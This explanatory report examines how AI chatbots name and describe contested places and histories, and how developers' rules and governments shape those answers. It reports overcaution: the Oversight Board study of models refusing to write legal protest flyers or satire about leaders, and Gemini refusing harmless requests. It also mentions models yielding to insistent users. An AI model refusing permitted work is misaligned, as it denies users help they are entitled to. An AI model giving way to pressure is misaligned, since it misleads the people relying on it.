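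Asking a model about both a statement and its reverse separates an opinion from a tendency to agree. The scale runs from −2 (strongly favourable to China) to +2 (strongly favourable to the United States). A model that agrees with the first statement scores −1. If it also agrees with the reverse, it scores +1, and its average is zero. Only a model that answers the two statements differently gets an average far from zero.

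These were the average scores on the South China Sea:

| Model | Developer's base | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | United States | 1.50 | −0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.27 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5.3 | United States | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Mistral Small | France | 0.41 | −1.32 |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | China | 0.22 | −0.54 |
| Grok 4.3 | United States | 0.20 | −1.79 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | China | 0.14 | −1.91 |
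| GLM 5.1 | China | 0.01 | −1.30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | United States | 0.00 | −0.70 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | China | −0.38 | −2.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | China | −1.73 | −1.91 |

All eleven models were more favourable to China in Mandarin. The average fell from about 0.2 to −1.0, and Grok, an American model, changed more than most of the Chinese models did. The sea's name can't explain the shift, because the English name contains the word "China", while the Mandarin question calls it the "South Sea".

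The effect also doesn't seem to come from simply using a language other than English. Across all seven topics, Mandarin moved the average by 0.84 points towards China, while Portuguese moved it by only 0.12. But on the statement that a formal American commitment to defend Taiwan would preserve stability more than undermine it, Claude and Grok leaned further towards the American side in Mandarin than in English.

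A score near zero doesn't necessarily mean a balanced answer. Seed 2.0 Lite, for example, gave neutral answers on the South China Sea 79% of the time. The statement also combines two legal questions. In 2016 an international tribunal found no legal basis for the historic rights China claimed over resources in much of the sea, a ruling China rejects. The tribunal did not decide who owns the islands. A careful answer would treat the waters and the islands separately, but the models could only choose a degree of agreement.

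*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used ten questions about Taiwan, written in English and in the traditional Chinese characters used there. Guey and colleagues say it found a language effect in the same direction as the one they found. If so, a model may give a Taiwanese user an answer closer to Beijing's view because people in Taiwan and mainland China both write in Chinese. One prompt, "Please introduce Taiwan as a country", already calls Taiwan a country, so a reply that does the same may not show what the model would call it otherwise.

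#### The Persian Gulf

In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models whether the disputed name "the Persian Gulf" is the correct description of the water between Iran and the Arabian Peninsula. They asked the question in three wordings and counted the majority answer. Eight models said yes, and only Mistral 7B, a small and old model, said no.

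This shows that the models accept the established English name, but not that they reject the other one. Someone could consistently say that "Persian Gulf" is correct in English and that "Arabian Gulf" is correct in an Arab government's documents. Five of the nine models also changed their answers in at least one of the other tests, which included adding an argument for the opposite view and changing the language.

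The language of the question had a larger effect on models' answers about some other disputes. Where the countries involved speak different languages, models reversed their position between languages in 36.7% of cases. For instance, in the dispute over islands in the Aegean Sea, GPT-4o mini favoured Greece when the question was in Greek and Turkey when it was in Turkish.

### When a defensible answer loses marks

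Tests of factual knowledge can contain disputes that their designers didn't intend. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions to estimate a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. Many of the reference answers come from Wikidata, a database maintained by volunteers. Some questions ask which country a mountain, island or cape is in, and the answer is disputed when two countries claim the place.

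Wikidata listed Loaita Cay, one of the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, under Vietnam, though China and the Philippines also claim it. It listed Cape Plaka, in Crimea, under Ukraine. Most countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, but Russia has occupied it since 2014. A model that placed Loaita Cay in the Philippines or Cape Plaka in Russia would be marked wrong, although the first answer reflects one of several claims and the second describes who controls the territory.

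A check of the difficult questions revealed the problem, and Li removed Loaita Cay from the test. For other contested places, Li kept Wikidata's answer as the correct one and added a caveat. The caveat may help a reader of the study, but a model that gives the other answer is still marked wrong.

Even a careful check can miss a dispute. Li also mentions Mount Ashley, on the island of South Georgia, which Wikidata listed under the United Kingdom. Li objects that South Georgia is a British overseas territory, not part of the United Kingdom itself. Argentina also claims the island, which is a stronger reason to doubt that the question has one answer.

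A few questions like these hardly affect a score out of 1,400. They would matter much more in a test about South-East Asia, or if a developer trained a model on the answers, because the model would learn to state one country's claim as fact. Rewriting the question usually solves the problem. For example, people in Hanoi, Manila and Beijing can all check the answer to "Which countries claim Loaita Cay?"

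### One question, five rules

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which sea a ship crosses on its way from Donghae, in South Korea, to Sakaiminato, in Japan. The only difficulty is what to call the water. The table shows the answer each of four users would get under five possible rules, with the Korean and Japanese names translated into English.

| Rule | Korean speaker in Seoul | Japanese speaker in Tokyo | Korean speaker in Osaka | English speaker in Toronto |
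|---|---|---|---|---|
| One standard name | Sea of Japan | Sea of Japan | Sea of Japan | Sea of Japan |
| Both names | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Name used where the user is | East Sea | Sea of Japan | Sea of Japan | Usually Sea of Japan |
| Name used in the question's language | East Sea | Sea of Japan | East Sea | Usually Sea of Japan |
| Neutral third name | A new name or a number | A new name or a number | A new name or a number | A new name or a number |

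A single standard name would please Japan and give everyone a word they can find in an atlas. But someone has to set the standard, and the IHO has retired its list, while the UN doesn't claim to name seas for the rest of the world. If the standard is the most common name in English, the rule becomes circular, because chatbots write a growing share of what people read and, by always choosing that name, help to keep it the most common.

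Using both names follows the wording of the UN resolution and gives South Korea what it asks for, though it disappoints Japan. Iran has been just as unhappy with the use of two names. In 2004 it banned a National Geographic atlas that printed "Arabian Gulf" in brackets beneath "Persian Gulf".

The rule also requires a decision about how many names to include and which comes first. North Korea and Russia border the same sea, and North Korea has its own name for it, the "East Sea of Korea". Vietnam also calls the South China Sea the "East Sea", so the name can be confusing without an explanation. If every government's name should be included, any government can get one onto the world's maps by decree, as the United States did with "Gulf of America".

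Choosing a place's name by the user's location satisfies each government within its own borders, which is useful for a company that wants to operate in all those countries. But it gives a Korean speaker in Osaka the Japanese name in a Korean sentence, and it can't determine which name to use in a single document for readers in two countries. In a disputed territory such as Crimea, it also requires taking a position on the dispute, because the model must decide whether the user is in Ukraine or Russia before it can choose the local name.

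A more natural rule is to follow the language of the question, and UNRIC notes that the UN may use different established names in different languages. This rule gives most people the word they expect. It helps less when the rivals share a language, as China and Taiwan do, or when neither side speaks the language of the question. It also produces the result Seo Kyung-duk complained about, where a model uses the Korean name in Korean but "Takeshima" in Japanese.

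A neutral third name would spare the model from choosing between the two countries, but the options here are either disputed or unfamiliar. Many English-language maps call the islets "Liancourt Rocks", after a French whaling ship whose crew sighted them in 1849. Many Koreans regard that name as a refusal to accept that the islets are theirs. For the sea, South Korea's president, Roh Moo-hyun, suggested "Sea of Peace" in 2006, and Japan turned the idea down. A passenger using the ship's chatbot wouldn't recognise that name or an IHO number, so the chatbot would have to explain it using the names it was meant to avoid.

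Leaving the name out doesn't avoid the dispute either. When Google Maps showed no name for the Persian Gulf in 2012, Iran threatened to sue.

For ordinary questions, the name used in the question's language seems the best of these choices. The model should add the other name when the user has used it, when the text is for readers in both countries, or when the question is about the dispute. This won't satisfy every government, but most users will understand the answer without having to look up a number. But the rule should apply only to names. A model can reasonably write "East Sea" in Korean and "Sea of Japan" in Japanese, but it shouldn't tell Russian speakers that Crimea belongs to Russia and Ukrainian speakers that it belongs to Ukraine.

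### Is it neutral to say "disputed"?

A model can draw complaints even by calling a place "disputed". In January 2024 Seo asked ChatGPT which country Dokdo belongs to, and it answered that the islets were an internationally disputed territory. The answer was similar in English and Japanese. Seo protested to OpenAI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Asked ChatGPT "Whose land is Dokdo?"*, he told the company that Dokdo is clearly Korean under international law and that it was incorrect to speak of a territorial dispute with Japan.

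ChatGPT was plainly right in the ordinary sense of "disputed", since Japan claims the islets and South Korea rejects the claim. But the word can also suggest that ownership is an open question, or that the two claims are about equally good. South Korea denies both. It already controls the islets, so it has little to gain from discussing who should own them, while Japan has repeatedly proposed taking the matter to the International Court of Justice.

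Japan takes the opposite position on the Senkaku Islands, which it controls and China claims, saying that no territorial dispute exists. Both governments reject the word "disputed" for islands they control, while Japan accepts it for islands it claims but does not control. The word therefore tends to help whichever side lacks control, even if the writer only means to report a disagreement.

A change in official status can have the same effect. In 2008 the US Board on Geographic Names, which sets place names for the American government, changed its listing of the islets from South Korean to "undesignated sovereignty". Many Koreans felt that they had lost something, even though the board had not said the islets were Japanese. South Koreans protested, and within about a week President Bush had the old listing restored.

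Saying nothing about the dispute can be worse. In 2025, Naver's AI search service stated Japan's claim to the islets as fact. Asia Business Daily's *Searching for "Japanese Territory" on Naver Shows Dokdo* quotes the answer, which used both names, "Dokdo (Takeshima)", but wasn't neutral because it didn't say that this was Japan's claim.

Seo objected to Naver's answer as he had to ChatGPT's, but the two mistakes, if both were mistakes, are very different. ChatGPT reported that a disagreement exists, while Naver's answer could have led a reader to think that Japan governs the islets. A Naver representative told the newspaper that the company had acted quickly and would try to base answers on search results better suited to the question. That might not solve the problem, because the Japanese foreign ministry is an excellent source on what Japan considers its territory, as long as the answer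 names it.

If models called every contested place "disputed", a government could cast doubt on a neighbour's territory just by announcing a claim to it. The word can also hide how much support each side has. In 2014 the UN General Assembly voted by 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions, to affirm Ukraine's territorial integrity and reject the referendum that Russia had used to justify annexing Crimea. Describing Crimea only as "disputed" leaves out that most of the countries that took a position sided with Ukraine.

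A model can usually avoid the word by giving the facts behind it. "South Korea controls the islets, which it calls Dokdo. Japan claims them and calls them Takeshima" is short and accurate, and it doesn't suggest that the claims are equally strong. Seo might still object to the mention of Japan's claim, and a Japanese campaigner might object that the Korean name comes first. But neither could say the answer was wrong about who controls the islets or who claims them.

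## How do AI developers decide what their models say?

In practice, the company that builds a chatbot decides whether it writes "East Sea" or "Sea of Japan", even if nobody there discusses the matter and the model repeats the most common name in its training text. Several companies publish rules for how their models should behave. They wrote these rules to cover every topic, so applying them to a country's customs or history takes some interpretation.

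### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI calls its rules the Model Spec. It released a new version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes this version as organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company also added a default about following relevant social norms.

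The new version seems to change little else that matters here. Mowshowitz (2026) compares the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

The version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules, and only OpenAI can change the "system" rules. Developers' instructions come next (developers are businesses that build products on OpenAI's models), followed by users' instructions and then guidelines that context by itself can override. A principle called "Assume an objective point of view" has user-level authority, so developers and users can set it aside if they do so explicitly.

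Under this principle, a model should answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones fairly and give each attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". It should avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists.

How widely a claim is accepted can differ from how well the evidence supports it, especially in disputes between countries. If Chinese schools teach that the kingdom of Goguryeo was Chinese, more than a billion people may accept it, but that doesn't make the evidence any stronger. The principle doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. If acceptance is measured worldwide, the version taught in a populous country has an advantage over the version taught in a small one.

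The principle doesn't mention governments either. On the most natural reading, a model should report Japan's claim to Dokdo as a significant view, but shouldn't treat the claim as evidence that the islets are Japanese.

Users can usually get a one-sided argument if they ask for one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an argument that Stalin was a good leader. The approved answer begins with the fact that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths, then gives the argument. OpenAI would therefore want its models to fulfil many of the requests for revisionist history that Ortu and colleagues used, as long as the answers also include the facts.

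OpenAI asks models to give cultural context and show respect when they describe "less mainstream" traditions or institutions. Its example is a question about the *jirga*, a council of elders that settles disputes in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The approved answer explains that many communities value these councils and that some rulings have drawn criticism for conflicting with national law or human rights standards. The rejected answer says modern courts should probably replace the councils.

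*Jirgas* are ordinary in rural Afghanistan, so "less mainstream" is an odd description of them and suggests that the writers had a Western mainstream in mind. The approved answer mentions objections from courts and human rights bodies but leaves out that women rarely take part in *jirgas*, so half the community has little say in the "locally trusted" decisions. Fraser's second condition addresses this problem.

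Writing a rule doesn't guarantee that models will follow it. In OpenAI's own tests of compliance with the Spec, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s out of 100.

### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic, which makes Claude, calls its rules a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules for action. But the two companies ask for much the same thing on settled facts and contested accounts. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on questions where informed people disagree, to prefer neutral words to loaded ones, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, even if some people dislike the answer.

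Anthropic is more explicit than OpenAI about official positions. It wants Claude's confidence to match the evidence, even when that means disagreeing with government or scientific bodies. A foreign ministry's statement would then be good evidence of the ministry's position, but the claims in it would be only as credible as the evidence behind them.

The constitution's guidance on local norms asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity. An earlier version, from 2023, told the model to prefer the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to people from non-Western traditions. Because that rule was about offence, it could have led the model to choose a polite but false response over an accurate one that people might not welcome.

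Google's published guidance for its Gemini app is much shorter. By default, Gemini should present several points of view on politically divisive topics unless the user asks for a particular one. This helps when accounts are contested, but it gives little guidance on how to weigh a strong account against a weak one.

xAI, which makes Grok, leans the other way on authority. In the instructions it made public in May 2025, it told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. A government's position would carry little weight under that rule, but neither might a consensus among historians. xAI published the instructions after Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a discredited claim, in reply to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. One such edit was enough to make a widely used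 chatbot repeat a falsehood about a country to people who hadn't asked about it.

### Versions for particular countries

In 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme offering to build AI systems with national governments, and aimed for ten projects in the first phase. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) said that how far the company would customise ChatGPT was a big open question, and an important one for countries choosing between American and Chinese systems.

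OpenAI has since set some limits, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). For the products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, it makes these commitments:

- Localisation may affect language or tone.
- It may not change "the substance or balance of facts presented".
- If the law requires OpenAI to leave something out, each affected response will tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it.
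- Responses will also identify any information that OpenAI has added.

The first pilot is a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, which incorporates the local curriculum and teaching methods.

These commitments resemble Kazeev and Phan's advice to tell users about legal restrictions. Under them, a Thai user who asked about the king would at least learn that part of the answer had been removed to comply with the law. OpenAI doesn't explain what it would do if a government also banned such notices, or required it to add something false.

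Tone and substance are also hard to separate. Estonians call the period of Soviet rule an occupation, while Russia maintains that Estonia joined the Soviet Union lawfully. If the Estonian version uses "occupation" where the standard version uses "Soviet rule", a developer could describe this as a change of language, but the word also presents one account to students as correct. "Occupation" has strong support from historians, so the standard version might be the one that needs changing.

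The balance of facts can shift even if nobody localises anything, as Popov's case showed. OpenAI's promise restricts only what the company does deliberately, so the company could keep it and still give Russian and Italian schoolchildren different accounts of history.

The gap is larger for products that other organisations build. The 2025 Spec allows developers to customise a model to match their preferred viewpoints, and OpenAI encourages them to follow its consumer commitments but doesn't require it. An education ministry could apparently build a history tutor that teaches only the official account. The ministry would still have to respect OpenAI's red lines, which prohibit using the models for manipulation or to erode participation in civic life, but a one-sided account of history might not cross them.

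A project in the United Arab Emirates may test these limits. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Looks to Localize ChatGPT for UAE Market*, OpenAI was adapting ChatGPT to the local Arabic dialect, with content restrictions that fit Emirati law and values. The article cites a Semafor report in which someone involved said a key goal was for the chatbot to "project a political line consistent with the monarchy's". OpenAI also planned to keep offering the standard ChatGPT there, changed only where the law required it.

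One anonymous remark doesn't establish what OpenAI agreed to. But if the remark is accurate, the goal is hard to reconcile with keeping the balance of facts unchanged, unless OpenAI regards the Emirati version as someone else's product. Keeping the standard version available helps because users could compare the two.

### The Gemini pictures

A developer can also introduce an error while trying to remove a bias. Image generators often drew mostly white men, as DALL-E 2 did when asked for CEOs. In February 2024 Google launched a Gemini feature for making pictures of people, which it had tuned to show a range of ethnicities. Users soon found that it did this in historical pictures too. When they asked for German soldiers of 1943, some of the pictures showed Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Other requests produced pictures of America's founders and of US senators of the 1800s as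 people of colour.

Google paused the generation of all images of people on 22 February, about three weeks after the launch. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the tuning hadn't allowed for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. He said the model had also become much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Google brought the feature back in late August, at first only for paying users.

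Variety was a reasonable aim for pictures of present-day doctors. But "a German soldier in 1943" belonged to an overwhelmingly white army that served a racist state. Showing that army as diverse misstates a settled fact and could make the regime look more tolerant than it was. Google had applied the same rule to both kinds of request. A rule against clichés about India could cause a similar error if it stopped a model from mentioning filter coffee in places where most people drink it.

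The case also shows that a company can act fast when an error embarrasses it. But people can spot a mistake in a picture at a glance, and far fewer would have noticed if Gemini had misdescribed the same soldiers in a paragraph of Odia.

### Refusing to criticise a king

Telling a model to respect local norms carries a different risk. In some countries, people limit what they say in public partly because the law punishes criticism. A model that learns from their public writing may learn those limits along with the culture.

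The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models treat such countries differently. The Board is a group of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. A trust funded by Meta pays for the Board, but Meta had no role in the study, which included a Meta model.

The researchers chose five countries that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five places that have no such laws or hardly enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each they picked four targets: a named leader, a public office, an institution and the government in general. In March 2026, they gave ten models seven requests in English about each target, sending each request to each model five times. Excluding technical failures, they collected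 13,524 responses. Software sorted these into refusals and completed requests, and its classifications matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time.

Two of the requests were for critical material, namely a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in a permissive place and 34% when it was in a restrictive one. The averages conceal large differences between models:

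| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

When asked for opinions, such as whether a leader had done a good job, models refused equally often for both groups, at 41%. They also refused nearly all requests to justify or satirise violence, wherever the target was.

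Some refusals cited the law. Gemini 3 Pro replied that it couldn't produce content that violates Thailand's *lèse-majesté* laws, which make it a crime to insult the king. Others cited a general policy that the model didn't apply consistently. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, and in one case said it couldn't criticise "any other political leader" either. But it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. As the Board points out, such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused.

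The Board sees the results as a sign that models may be carrying censorship across borders. In its example, a model may refuse to help people in Brisbane make a flyer against the Chinese government, although the flyer is legal in Australia.

The flyer requests don't quite test that example. They began by saying there was a protest in the target's own country, so a model could reasonably infer that someone would be handing out the flyers in, say, Riyadh. The researchers sent the requests from an Australian internet address, but a model normally receives only the text. Some refusals may therefore reflect the risk to the protester. Elsewhere in the study, when models advised against protesting, 57% of their explanations mentioned risk for restrictive countries, compared with 12% for permissive places. Risk explains the limerick refusals less well, although models refused limericks less often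 than flyers.

Taiwan doesn't fit the Board's explanation either. It has strong protections for free speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The model may have learned to be cautious about anything politically sensitive, rather than about local laws in particular. The study covered only ten places, so it's hard to tell which explanation is right. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were about 8.6 times higher for restrictive countries, but the plausible range is 2.8 to 27.

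The Board acknowledges that it can't determine the cause. The OECD's monitor is less careful about this, and its entry, *AI Chatbots Amplify Government Censorship, Restricting Global Free Expression*, classifies the findings as an "AI Incident" because the systems' outputs "reflect and extend government censorship".

Whatever the cause, the study's findings are a problem for anyone who wants models to defer to local norms. Many Thais sincerely revere their monarchy, and a respectful description of it may be accurate. But Thais who don't revere it risk prison if they write so, so their views are hard to find in the public record. A developer that learns a country's norms from its public text, or from its government, will tend to mistake a lack of published dissent for agreement. It is safer for a model to describe the norm and the law that enforces it, without making users in other countries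 obey either.

### Should companies have this much discretion?

One argument for leaving these decisions to developers is that they can apply the same standard everywhere, whereas memory laws differ from country to country. Under OpenAI's or Anthropic's rules, a model's answers should follow the evidence in every country. This argument is weakened by the fact that models don't yet apply the rules evenly, as the flyers show. Still, critics can measure a model against a published standard.

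Companies also act quickly. The French and German historians spent years on their joint textbook, whereas Google withdrew a faulty feature within weeks. But changes made quickly can also introduce mistakes, as the edit to Grok's instructions did. Speed is most useful when the facts are settled and everyone can see what the correction should be.

The strongest argument for letting companies decide is that they are more independent than ministries, because ministries would be judging their own governments' conduct. OpenAI has pledged not to use its hidden instructions to make ChatGPT less objective, and no ministry that approves a single history textbook has promised anything similar. But companies are only partly independent. All six companies in the Oversight Board's study tell users not to break local laws, and Axios noted that OpenAI designed its programme for countries partly to fit the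 Trump administration's goal of beating China in AI.

However, nobody gave the companies a mandate to make these decisions. OpenAI seems uneasy about the role. It prefers models that follow instructions to models that decide what is good for society, because otherwise the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It has also run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its proposed rules, though it admits that these don't yet reflect broad perspectives. Nobody elects the editors of encyclopedias either, as defenders can point out, but readers can choose among many encyclopedias and see who wrote them, while much of the world relies on a handful of models.

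Those models also come from very few countries. Five of the six companies in the Board's study are American and the other is Chinese. A company's home country doesn't determine its models' answers, as Grok's responses about the South China Sea showed. But the people who write the rules decide what counts as "mainstream", and few of them have attended a *jirga*. Hiring more widely would help, as long as the new staff can change the rules.

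The commercial objection is harder to answer. A company that wants to sell a national version needs the government's approval, and the government will care most about the subjects where its own account is weakest. Developers can reply that they would lose trust everywhere else if they were caught flattering one government. That risk restrains them only if outsiders can detect the flattery, so OpenAI's promise to mark every omission and addition is probably its most valuable commitment. An unmarked change in emphasis would be much harder to detect.

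### Asking for a correction

A user who finds an error in an answer from ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can press a button to mark it as bad and type what is wrong. The company may use such reports to improve later models, but it normally gives the user no decision or reasons. A museum or ministry can write to the company and may get more attention, but it has no right to an answer either.

Even a willing company may struggle to correct a model, because a false sentence isn't stored in one place where someone can delete it. The developer has several options:

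- It can add an instruction, which works quickly but may spill over into other answers, much as Google's tuning did.
- It can block certain outputs, which removes true statements along with false ones.
- It can have the model look up better sources, which helps only when it searches and uses what it finds.
- It can train the model further, which takes longer and may not carry over to other languages.

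European data protection law gives people a right to have false personal data corrected, but this can be hard to do with an AI model. In April 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and could only block information about the person more broadly. The right covers only living people, so it wouldn't help someone who objects to an error about a dead independence activist, a kingdom or a pickled dish.

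The complaints known to have succeeded mostly involve products in which a company can change one item. Google removed the word "Chinese" from its English translation of the Korean for kimchi cabbage, and Naver acted quickly on its answer about Japanese territory. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed anything after Seo's complaint about Dokdo. Companies don't publish how many factual complaints they receive about countries or how many they accept, so outsiders can't tell whether they treat a complaint from Kampala the same as one from Seoul.

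A complaint is more useful if it includes the exact question, the language, the date, the model's name and several answers to the same question. Answers vary between attempts, so one correct answer later doesn't show that the company has fixed anything. It also helps to specify the kind of mistake. A developer can check a wrong date against a source, but someone who complains that an answer favours one side is asking the developer to change how it weighs the evidence. That person may do better to challenge the written rule, which OpenAI says it will keep revising in response to feedback.

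## What have governments and campaigners done, and what has been proposed?

An individual who wants a chatbot corrected can do little more than write to the company. Governments and organised campaigns can recruit volunteers to look for errors, ban certain outputs, set conditions when they buy AI, pay for a model of their own, work together to test models, or publish text in the hope that it will be used to train models. Each method gives different people control over what counts as correct.

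### Correction campaigns

In July 2025 South Korea's heritage agency announced a contest for students, the National Heritage AI Learning Challenge, which ran until 17 August. Participants had to correct a chatbot that gave a wrong answer about Korean heritage, then send in screenshots of the correction and the new answer. The best entries won a small prize. Asia Business Daily's *Correcting Inaccurate Historical Information in Generative AI* gives an example of the errors the agency had in mind. A chatbot asked who created the Korean alphabet, originally called Hunminjeongeum, might answer that King Sejo based it on a script brought from China. In fact King Sejong created it in 1443, and the agency's website cites the royal annals as evidence.

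The agency is a reasonable judge of this question because it points to a source that historians can check, but the method of correction is weak. Telling a chatbot that it is wrong usually changes only that conversation, because the correction becomes part of the text the model is responding to. The company may use the exchange to train a later model, but the student can't know whether it does. Models also tend to give way when a user insists, so a student who argued for the wrong king might also have got a screenshot of the chatbot agreeing.

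In a second programme, young "AI cultural heritage ambassadors" look for errors. The National Research Institute of Cultural Heritage, a state body, runs it with VANK (the Voluntary Agency Network of Korea), a private group that trains young people to promote the country online. The first group worked from 30 December 2025 to 30 January 2026. The second, with 76 members, worked from 29 June to 26 July.

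The second group's best-known discovery concerned Deoksugung, a palace in Seoul with a fountain in front of a Western-style stone hall. According to Asia Business Daily's *Deoksugung Fountain Mistaken for Changdeokgung Pond?*, AI had drawn the fountain as a pond resembling one in another palace's garden. A model trained on many pictures of Korean palace ponds and few of this fountain could easily make that mistake.

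It is unclear whether anyone fixed the fountain error. A subheading in a ZDNet Korea article by Jeong Jin-seong (2026) credits the ambassadors with correcting it, but the text describes only how they found it. The institute chose 19 outstanding participants and promised them a tour of heritage sites. It doesn't seem to have published a comparison of models' output before and after the programme.

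The ambassadors also made short videos about prehistoric rock carvings and a podcast about an ancient king's tomb, in Korean, English, Chinese and Spanish. These may do more good than arguing with a chatbot, because an AI search service can find a podcast transcript and a developer may include it in future training data.

VANK has also tried to correct the pages that models learn from. In August 2026 it examined the websites of ten foreign institutions, including NASA, UNESCO and National Geographic, and reported 11 distortions of Korean history. According to Seoul Shinmun, a Korean newspaper, some pages showed the Great Wall of China extending into Korea, and others played down the ancient kingdoms of Goguryeo and Balhae. VANK said it would ask for corrections and try to stop AI from learning the errors.

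This is a sensible place to intervene, because one corrected page can affect many models. But the list mixes different kinds of claims. Archaeologists can investigate how far a wall ran, though they may disagree about the oldest remains. Whether Goguryeo belongs to Korean or Chinese history is contested, and VANK exists to promote one of the countries involved. The main safeguard is that VANK can only request changes, which NASA and National Geographic can refuse after consulting their own experts.

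### Bans and content rules

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to uphold "core socialist values" in services they offer to the public. They prohibit output that incites subversion, damages the country's image or undermines national unity. A draft from April 2023 also required AI content to be true and accurate. The final version keeps the political prohibitions absolute but only requires companies to take effective measures to make content more accurate, presumably because no developer could have guaranteed the truth of every answer.

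A technical standard from 2024, which has since become a national standard, sets out how companies should check their models:

1. Before using a source of training text, the developer takes a sample. If more than 5% of it is illegal or harmful, the developer may not use the source.
2. Before launch, testers put at least 1,000 questions to the model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
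3. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it ought to refuse.
4. It may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of questions that it ought to answer. These include questions about China's political system, culture, customs, geography, history and heroes.

The last requirement means that a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid Chinese history altogether. The company writes the test questions, but it has to satisfy regulators before offering the service, so the state has the final say. Under the rules, it matters little whether a fact is settled. An accurate description of soldiers killing protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would be far riskier for a company than a wrong date for a Tang dynasty poem.

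The rules apply to services in mainland China, but people elsewhere can download Chinese models, and the rules may still have some effect on how those models answer. DeepSeek's answers about Korean history could be an example.

Turkey moved to block xAI's chatbot Grok in July 2025 after it posted vulgar remarks about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his late mother in response to questions on the social network X. Some media said it had also insulted Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the country's founder. According to an Associated Press report carried by Newsday, Ankara's public prosecutor cited a threat to public order under Turkey's internet law, and a criminal court ordered a ban on access. Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, said the authorities had based the case on about 50 posts.

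The court did not need to decide whether Grok had said anything false about Turkey, since most insults are neither true nor false. The order may have protected the feelings of people who revere Atatürk, but it does not show how to correct a chatbot's errors about history. A prosecutor could also use the same power against an accurate answer.

Some countries have broader laws on history that could affect chatbots. Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law prohibits using the internet to distort history or deny the achievements of the revolution. In Russia, it has been a crime since 2014 to knowingly spread false information about what the Soviet Union did in the Second World War. Legislators wrote these laws with human speakers in mind, and "knowingly" is hard to apply to a language model. Prosecutors could more easily charge a person who published the model's answer, or the authorities could threaten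 to block the service.

Even a government without such a law can pressure a developer. In February 2024 an Indian user asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies as fascist, but its answers about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky were more evasive. A junior minister said the answer about Modi broke Indian law. On 1 March the technology ministry told companies to get permission before releasing unreliable or under-tested models. It withdrew that demand two weeks later, after the industry protested.

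The user's complaint about unequal treatment was fair, but a rule against false statements would not have covered Gemini's answer, which reported an accusation that people do make. The minister was objecting to which accusations the model's answers included.

### Conditions on what governments buy

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, but it doesn't prohibit any output. The first principle, "truth-seeking", requires models to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily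 see them.

The order criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders, much as Gemini did in its pictures. Under the order, contracts must require the supplier to pay for shutting a system down if the government ends the contract because the model violated the principles.

In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance requiring agencies to ask suppliers for basic documents about how a model works and how people may use it, and for a way to report outputs that break the principles. The guidance includes no list of historical facts and no standard test, so in practice contracting officials, most of whom aren't historians, have to judge accuracy.

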